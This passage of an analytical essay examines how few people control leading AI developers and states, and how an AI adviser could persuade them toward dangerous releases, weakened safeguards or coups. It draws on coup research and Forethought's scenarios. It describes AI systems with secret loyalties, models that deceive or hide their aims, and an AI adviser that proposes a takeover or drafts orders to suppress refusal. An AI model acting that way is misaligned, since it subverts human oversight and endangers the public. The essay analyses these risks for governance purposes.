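More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered to hire them. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. Executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that this would be consistent with OpenAI's mission, and Sutskever disagreed. He signed the employees' letter and later said he did so to try to save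 the company. Altman came back under a new board, and of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The board needed only four people to make its decision, and no court or shareholder overruled it. The decision failed because it depended on hundreds of people continuing to work for the company, and Microsoft had made it easy for them to leave.

Sutskever testified that during the same weekend, the directors had a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival developer, about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He was unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. If the talks had succeeded, a handful of people would have put two leading AI developers under one management, although OpenAI's staff might have walked out over that too.

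Staff cannot be relied on to stop a dangerous decision. When OpenAI's employees acted together, they were defending a popular leader, and many owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival. Objections about safety have had less effect. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned and said the company had not given the team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Hetzner reports that former employees had a reason to keep quiet, because their exit agreements meant they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have existed.

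If an AI persuaded a popular chief executive to do something dangerous, the directors could still dismiss the executive by majority vote, but after 2023 they would have good reason to fear losing the company if they tried.

### Who controls the leading developers now

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints the company's directors and can remove them. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's board had eight members, including Altman, so a majority of five could decide. Nearly all eight also sat on the company's board, which makes the Foundation a weak check on it.

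The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, according to Delaware's attorney general, who had to decide whether to oppose the reorganisation. The committee had four members at the end of 2025. If it decides by majority, stopping a release takes three votes, so a persuader who wants the release to go ahead needs to win over only two members.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's structure is more complicated. In November 2026 it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion in total. The buyers have little influence over the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, a trust and the company's seven co-founders hold most of the control between them.

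The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, which is meant to let them weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and three later. It now chooses four of seven, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports.

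Four of the trust's five seats were occupied in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. If they decide by simple majority, three people can replace most of the board. But the trust agreement was not public that month, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trustees also choose their own successors, so a persuader who won over a majority might be able to fill the empty seat with an ally.

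The co-founders jointly own a company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the founders, four out of seven, decides how to cast those votes. If they can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

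Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of share, which votes only on limited matters. Overruling the trust would therefore take far more people than controlling it, but the founders would start with an advantage in persuading their own staff.

An empty seat on the board itself can also change how many directors are needed to carry a decision. Before the share sale, six of the seven seats were filled and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, as loops explains. Amodei and any two other directors could therefore win a tied vote, unless he had a conflict of interest. With every seat filled, a decision would need four votes.

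#### Companies with a controlling founder

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, held about 61% of the shareholder votes in 2025 because his shares carry ten votes each. He can therefore replace the board that is supposed to supervise him.

Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. According to filings from before that purchase, he held more than three quarters of SpaceX's votes. His co-founders at OpenAI had refused him this kind of control. Altman testified that in 2017 Musk insisted on complete control of a planned for-profit arm. Musk said he wanted it only at first, but wouldn't commit to that in a contract. When his co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

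Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, but neither has a majority alone. They no longer run Alphabet day to day, but together they can replace the board that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to.

Less is known about Chinese developers. DeepSeek, one of the most prominent, is a private company that discloses little about how it makes decisions. According to press reports from early 2025, based on company records, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held a stake of about 84%. This suggests that he can make decisions alone, unless the Chinese government objects.

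| Developer | Who can choose most of the directors | Fewest people needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | 5 of 8 |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | 3 of 4, if trustees decide by majority |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | 2 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | 1 |
| DeepSeek | Liang, as far as is known | 1 |

Akkar's result about committees suggests that having few people in control isn't necessarily bad, because one very demanding decision-maker can be harder to persuade than a group. But these founders gained control by starting successful companies, which doesn't select for unusual caution.

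### Who approves a release

Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a company, and a persuader who wants a particular model released may not need to persuade the board. Toner said OpenAI's directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

The companies' safety policies have since set out who decides on a release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an internal group of experts advise on the risks but leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the chief executive and a designated safety officer to agree, and then to inform the board and the trust before going ahead. So one or two people have been able to decide on a release unless others saw a reason to intervene.

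Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the IPO filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. The company must tell them in advance about some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give them time to act through the directors they chose. The board's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

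A right to intervene is useful only to people who know what is happening. Sutskever's memo alleged that Altman had misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board. OpenAI released the model in November 2023, when Sutskever was the company's chief scientist and one of its six directors. Two years later, he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

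Requiring a second signature helps only if the second person is hard to replace. A chief executive who appoints the safety officer can replace a sceptical one with someone more agreeable, as South Korea's President Yoon did with his defence minister.

The persuader could also be the company's own model. Staff at AI developers use their company's models heavily, so the chief executive, the safety officer and the people who write the risk report might all consult the same system about whether its successor is safe.

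### From a bad decision to a catastrophe

A president with nuclear weapons can kill millions of people with an order, but the head of an AI company can't. A bad decision at a developer makes a catastrophe more likely, though other things also have to go wrong for one to happen.

If a company releases a model that can help people make biological weapons, an attack still requires someone who wants to use it that way, gets past any safeguards, obtains materials and isn't stopped by the authorities. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it as soon as it notices the danger. It can't do this if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone may have copied them. DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models. Persuading one person to publish dangerous weights is therefore much more serious than persuading them to offer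 the model as a service.

Removing a safeguard from a model already in use is easier to reverse than a release. If a company removed a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, engineers would have to make the change, customers or outside testers might notice it, and the company could restore the filter. Harm would follow only if an attacker took advantage in the meantime. A persuader might still prefer this decision because it attracts much less attention than a release and could look like a routine fix for a filter that blocks too many harmless questions.

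The third dangerous decision is to let AI systems do AI research with too little human checking. This could lead to catastrophe if the systems were misaligned, passed their goals on to their successors, and gained enough access to act before anyone noticed. The process would probably take months and give staff many chances to intervene. But outsiders would see little of it because it would happen inside the company, and staff would rely on AI systems to review work they no longer had time to read themselves.

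Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making automated AI research the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A persuader would therefore have little persuading to do to get the company to go ahead. Anthropic must still decide how much checking to require and when to slow down, and a persuader could do harm there by winning many small arguments about whether a particular check is worth the delay.

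Some of the most dangerous decisions would be refusals to act. If staff discovered that a model already in use was deceiving its users, someone would have to order it withdrawn. At a company whose controlling founder is also chief executive, persuading that one person to wait another month could be enough to keep the model in use.

### A release stopped and a promise dropped

Internal checks can stop an important product. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

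Cancelling the release was expensive for a company competing closely with Anthropic and Google, so it is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can change what the company does. Someone who wanted to release the model anyway would have had to explain away results that many employees already knew about. Testing would be a much weaker check on a model that behaved well only when it was being tested. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

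Anthropic's experience shows how easily a company can change its own rules. Its earlier safety policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited this decision when it organised a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's October filing was consistent with that decision. The company would let outside evaluators work inside it even if no one else did, but other steps to slow AI development would have to apply to the whole industry.

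Anthropic had a serious argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the world may end up with equally powerful AI from less careful companies. But the change also shows that a company's promise lasts only until the people who made it change their minds. No rival, customer or public shareholder could veto it. Someone who wants a safeguard removed can try to persuade the few people who write the policy, and might succeed with a partly true argument.

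### What governments can stop

The European Union has the clearest legal power over models on sale. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market, and fine a company that refuses. A recall can't retrieve published weights, and it would do little about a model that a US company used only for its own research.

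California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, which makes it harder for a persuaded chief executive to hide a bad decision. But it doesn't let the state block a release.

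In early December 2026, no US federal law gave the government a general power to block dangerous AI models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, the AI policy publication Transformer described three major bills that would let the government do so, but Congress had passed none of them. China requires companies to register many AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, so officials can refuse to register them.

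A regulator that could block a release would give a veto to people outside the company whose pay and careers didn't depend on the product. The protection would be weaker if the regulator relied on the company's own account of its tests. The veto would also concentrate power in the regulator, and someone who wanted to keep a safe and useful model off the market, or to favour one company over another, could try to persuade it.

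### Do rivals make persuasion harder?

Competition protects against some catastrophes. If the head of one developer tried to use its AI to take over a country, other companies and governments with similar systems could help resist. So a persuader would need to win over several companies, or one with a large lead. This protection would fade if automated research let one company pull far ahead.

Having more companies makes it easier for a persuader to bring about a dangerous release, because persuading any one of them is enough. If there are six developers and a persuader has an independent 5% chance of getting each to release a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A voluntary pause requires every leading company to agree, so a persuader who wants the race to continue needs only one to refuse and can concentrate on the least cautious.

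Competition also pushes every board not to delay, because each can tell itself that a less responsible company would then take the lead. That may well be true, so an AI adviser could argue it persuasively without inventing anything, and the same advice could convince several boards at once. Share sales add to the pressure, and in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects this to happen at Anthropic. Public shareholders there can't outvote the founders, but they can sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and keep staff who are partly paid in shares.

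A binding rule for all developers would weaken the argument about rivals, because a board that delayed a release would know its competitors faced the same tests. Without such a rule, a careful board can withhold its own company's models but can't stop another company from releasing something just as dangerous.

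## Do orders from the top get carried out?

OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Sam Altman, but they had to take him back because the staff threatened to leave. Rulers depend on even more people. A president can sign a decree alone, but soldiers have to enforce it, officials have to process it, and enough powerful people have to tolerate it for the president to stay in office. Someone who persuades only the president still depends on all of these people.

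### The supporters a ruler needs

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, tries to work out whose support rulers depend on. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) summarises and tests the book's selectorate theory, which describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. This coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy but only a few generals in a military dictatorship.

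Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on staying in power. If the winning coalition has ten members, the ruler can give each of them $10 million. If it has ten million members, the same money comes to $10 each, so the ruler does better to spend it on roads and hospitals that everyone can use.

The size of the selectorate affects how loyal the ten supporters are. If they bring the ruler down, the successor will also need ten supporters, but may choose different people. With a selectorate of 1,000, a supporter who defects has about a 1% chance of being among the new ten, so they give up $10 million for an expected $100,000. With a selectorate of 20, the chance is 50%, so the ruler has to pay more to keep everyone loyal.

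A handful of generals could remove a ruler who depends on a small coalition of supporters. But those generals have a lot to lose by trying if many others could take their places. This helps a persuader who has already won over the ruler, because those best placed to object are also the people the ruler pays best. They would be more likely to object to an order that endangered them too.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than it first appeared. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues needed to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy. But they controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size couldn't explain. Clarke and Stone point out that this method attributes any effect the two share to coalition size, and gives the same estimate as ignoring democracy. When Clarke and Stone controlled for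 democracy properly, 28 of the book's 70 results were no longer statistically significant, and another five were significant in the opposite direction. For example, larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending instead of higher.

The theory's creators accepted the criticism of their method but, after running new tests, still maintain that coalition size predicts what governments provide. A more basic problem, raised in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, is that many autocracies have no working rules for replacing a leader, so it is hard to say who belongs to either group. The theory therefore explains well why a ruler's inner circle stays loyal, but a persuader can't use it to work out how many people to approach.

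### Joining the side that will win

Coups show what happens when the people who carry out orders have to choose whom to obey. For *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He considers a coup a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the idea that it is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

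Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer who ends up on the losing side will go to prison, a loss of 10. The officer prefers the government, so joining the plotters is a further loss of 1, whoever wins. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, the expected loss is 1 + 10(1 − p) from joining and 10p from staying loyal, so the officer should join if p is above 55%. An officer who prefers the plotters just as strongly should join if p is above 45%. An officer's political views therefore affect the decision only when the chance of success is between 45% and 55%.

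This is why plotters try to seize the radio station. Singh advises them to use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that the rest of the army is with them, rather than to justify themselves. If officers believe the announcement, it becomes true. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Yeltsin's camp convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters then doubted that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

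Orbach, a historian of failed coups in Germany and Japan, thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups Singh studied in detail were in Ghana. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were starting to think the rebellion would succeed, until the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a television station and announced their victory, a tactic Singh considers effective. But President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

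These cases fit a modified version of Singh's theory, in which ideology can matter because it helps people predict each other. Japanese officers revered the emperor, and each knew that the others did too, so they could all tell from his order which side would win.

An AI system that advised the whole officer corps could have a similar effect, because it could tell every officer at the same moment that the others had already joined. It would only have to change what officers believe about each other, which is hard to check in a crisis. But the same mechanism usually helps a legitimate leader, because an officer who gets an order through the normal channels expects everyone else to obey it, so refusing alone seems dangerous and pointless.

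### How often coups succeed

About half of coup attempts succeed. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares six datasets, with success rates from 40% to 51%. The paper's own dataset covers 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017 and divides the plotters into elite officers, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and members of a ruling junta, and combat officers, who had no share in political power. Elite officers succeeded in 76% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%.

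Singh, who sorted plotters by rank, also found that senior officers succeeded more often. Senior people have the contacts and authority to make a coup's success look certain. But they may also be better at judging when to try, in which case part of the gap comes from timing rather than influence.

These rates overstate a persuader's chances because they leave out most plots that never led to an attempt. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) excludes plots and rumours because governments sometimes invent them to justify a crackdown. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Including the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. Many other conspiracies must have left no record.

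So winning over one senior general matters much more than winning over several colonels, which fits the claim about key individuals. But the record comes mainly from Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Middle East, and often from countries where officers had seen coups succeed before. In an established democracy, where coups are almost unheard of, a general who ordered troops to seize the parliament would have to convince them that everyone else was about to join in.

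### Would soldiers refuse?

Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) reports on a University of Massachusetts survey of 818 active-duty US troops in June 2025. Only 9% said they would "obey any order". But when asked about particular crimes, only between a third and half said they would refuse to torture prisoners, use a nuclear weapon against a city, or kill civilians by shooting or starvation.

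The answers also depended on what the troops had just been thinking about. Of those asked about bombing a city first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to refuse by eight percentage points. A staff lawyer who asks at the right moment whether an order is legal might therefore lead more troops to refuse an unlawful one, and a leader's AI adviser might prevent this by drafting orders that never mention the law.

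Telling a survey researcher that you would disobey an unlawful order is easier than disobeying a commander. Charli Carpenter, who directs the research group, calls whether troops would disobey "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Troops can face a court martial for obeying an unlawful order or for disobeying a lawful one. In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, Maurer (2026) warns that without a clear definition, troops risk obeying unlawful orders.

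Mass protests against Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, began in February 2019. The army forced him out and did not fire on protesters during the following year. While the protests were going on, Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, used Facebook advertisements to survey 2,235 people who said they were serving or former members of the military. To screen out impostors, Grewal asked whether a sergeant or a corporal ranks higher and dropped anyone who got it wrong. Of the rest, 73.5% expected the military to refuse an order to repress the protesters, and 10.5% expected it to agree.

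The sample wasn't representative, and about two thirds of respondents had already left the military. But Grewal asked them what "the military" would do rather than what they would do themselves, partly because soldiers base their choice on what they expect other soldiers to do. If most soldiers expect the military to refuse, a leader who orders a crackdown is in the same position as the Soviet plotters in 1991.

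The same army had killed hundreds of people when it put down riots in 1988, so it had not always shown restraint. Grewal attributes the change mainly to the protesters, who stayed peaceful and chanted that the army and the people were brothers, and to regret over the civil war of the 1990s. In an experiment within the survey, people became more likely to expect repression when reminded that the opposition wanted democratic control of the armed forces, or that Russia, the army's main supplier, backed the regime.

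Rank made a difference too. In Brookings' *Algeria's uprising*, which reports an earlier stage of this research, soldiers and junior officers largely agreed with the protesters' demands, while senior officers were more resistant. Someone who had persuaded the generals still could not have counted on the conscripts to obey.

Leaders can prepare for refusal by choosing who serves. In 2011, Syria's Bashar al-Assad could use an army dominated by his Alawite minority against a largely Sunni uprising, and Bahrain's Sunni monarchy did much the same against Shia protesters. Refusal is a weaker check on a leader who has had years to choose who serves in the army.

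### Speed, secrecy and divided work

People often refuse orders by delaying. Some of the US troops said they would ask questions, create a diversion, go absent without leave or become "violently ill". South Korean soldiers also stalled in 2024, carrying out their orders too slowly to stop the National Assembly from voting. These tactics don't work if the whole operation takes only minutes.

Secrecy removes another protection, because soldiers who don't know that other units are refusing orders can't follow their example. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest voltage. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 reached it. Some volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake, so the numbers may exaggerate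 how obedient people are, but the two refusals had a very large effect. Air Force Times reports that the criminologist Eva Whitehead found the same pattern in real cases of soldiers who disobeyed illegal orders. When some refused, others found it easier to refuse, and open refusals were the most effective.

Dividing up the work makes each part look harmless. In one of Milgram's experiments, volunteers only assisted while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. An official who compiles a list of addresses may not know that the police will use it to arrest opposition politicians. The work of a nuclear launch is fast, secret and divided, which helps explain why launch crews check only that an order is genuine.

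Whether orders get carried out may depend most on how easily the leader can replace people who refuse. Suppose a job needs ten particular people, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten agree is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the leader can instead use any ten from a group of 20, the chance that at least ten agree is about 98%. Refusal stops a leader when the people who refuse have skills or positions that nobody else can fill in time.

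### Replacing the people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to follow criminal orders has limited what rulers can do. If AI systems did these people's work, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

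The report identifies three ways AI could make coups more likely. One is that institutions could openly replace people with AI systems that obey a single leader. A head of state could argue that the army's robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Their designers might train them to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding what they should do when the two conflict.

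The head of an AI company could also order its AI systems to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, which would pass them on to later generations. Some of those later models might eventually control weapons. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought considers the deception in current systems basic and easy to detect.

The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials could control far more capable AI than anyone else and use it to plan a takeover, hack into military systems or design new weapons. Hacking could bring about a coup only if the army already relied widely on autonomous systems, but planning a conventional coup with AI or secretly building new weapons wouldn't require the army to have automated anything.

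All of this assumes much stronger AI than existed when Forethought wrote. The systems would have to outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and control robots that can fully replace soldiers. The loyalty scenarios also require governments and armies to use such systems widely, but armies wouldn't have to replace every soldier, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Partial replacement would also make a difference in the earlier example of ten indispensable jobs. The chance that the order goes through would rise from 3% to 17% if machines took over five of the jobs, and to 70% if they took over nine.

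Forethought focuses mainly on leaders who want power, and some of its routes, such as hacking, don't involve persuasion. But it expects many would-be usurpers to act only if they see a clear chance, and an AI adviser could point one out. In one of its scenarios, the head of a government AI project worries that the Pentagon will misuse his work. His AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he agrees. The army soon deploys these systems, and when the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the project head orders combat robots to surround the White House. The adviser had to persuade only one person, because machines had replaced the project's researchers and robots were doing the work of soldiers.

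A ruler who no longer needs people's work may also have less reason to keep them content. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that leaders who fear a revolution can restrict freedoms such as assembly or offer more public services, and that their choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. Forethought expects taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect to oil wealth, which often makes governments less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens.

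### How strong are the safeguards?

Armies are usually slow to buy new weapons and even slower to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions hand over grave decisions only after long trials. Their essay leaves out military AI, but the argument should apply strongly to armed machines that could attack their owners. Forethought agrees that armies will be cautious, but expects rivalry with other countries to make them less so, especially in a war. A robot army would also take time to build, so a persuader who wants a coup this year couldn't rely on one. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production, but it acknowledges that robots still need significant progress to match people at every task.

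Buying from several suppliers would help against secret loyalties, because one company's systems could monitor another's and no single company could subvert the whole force. Forethought recommends this but warns that the suppliers must not all design their products with the same AI model, because one hidden loyalty could then spread to every supplier's products.

The safeguard closest to human refusal is to train AI systems to reject unlawful orders. Forethought wants developers to train them to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. It also suggests that fully autonomous weapons could be barred from ever firing on a country's own citizens, and that people should be able to switch them off remotely.

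Such training could make machines refuse more reliably than soldiers. The US survey suggests that about half or more of soldiers might obey an order to shoot civilians. But soldiers each decide separately, while copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, so the outcome would depend on how well one company trained that model. If ten copies replaced the ten people in the earlier example, and the model had a 30% chance of refusing, the order would be carried out 70% of the time instead of 3%. If the model had a 99% chance of refusing, the order would be carried out only 1% of the time.

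A leader could also try to persuade AI systems. Forethought expects military leaders to use AI to write legal justifications that would get AI systems to support a coup. A good argument might convince only some human officers, but one that convinced a single copy of a model would probably convince every copy. Deciding in advance what an AI system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal is also hard. People may not want armed AI systems to settle such disputes, and a leader who controls how the systems are trained could stop them from refusing orders.

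Forethought replies that safeguards can help even if a leader can break them, because having to rewrite contracts, retrain models and overrule auditors gives other people time to notice. Safeguards work best if they are already in place, because a new president would find it easier not to introduce a rule than to abolish one openly.

### How far this has gone

In late 2026, armies still need people to carry out their orders. The best-known military use of AI this year, the Maven system in the war against Iran, sped up the flow of information to commanders. Staff officers usually do this work, and they are among the people who might notice and question something wrong with an order. Some drones in the war in Ukraine can steer themselves to a target after losing contact with their operator, but soldiers still launch and supply them. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous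 weapons to leave room for human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons.

In civilian government, too, officials use chatbots to draft and summarise, but one person still signs the arrest warrant and another makes the arrest. Thousands of people could therefore still refuse a monstrous order from a president, though fewer of them might have read the original documents rather than a summary.

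AI developers have gone furthest in handing skilled work to AI, and Anthropic has made automating AI research central to its plans. OpenAI's staff threatened to walk out in 2023, but if a company automates its research, its engineers will no longer be able to stop a project by leaving.
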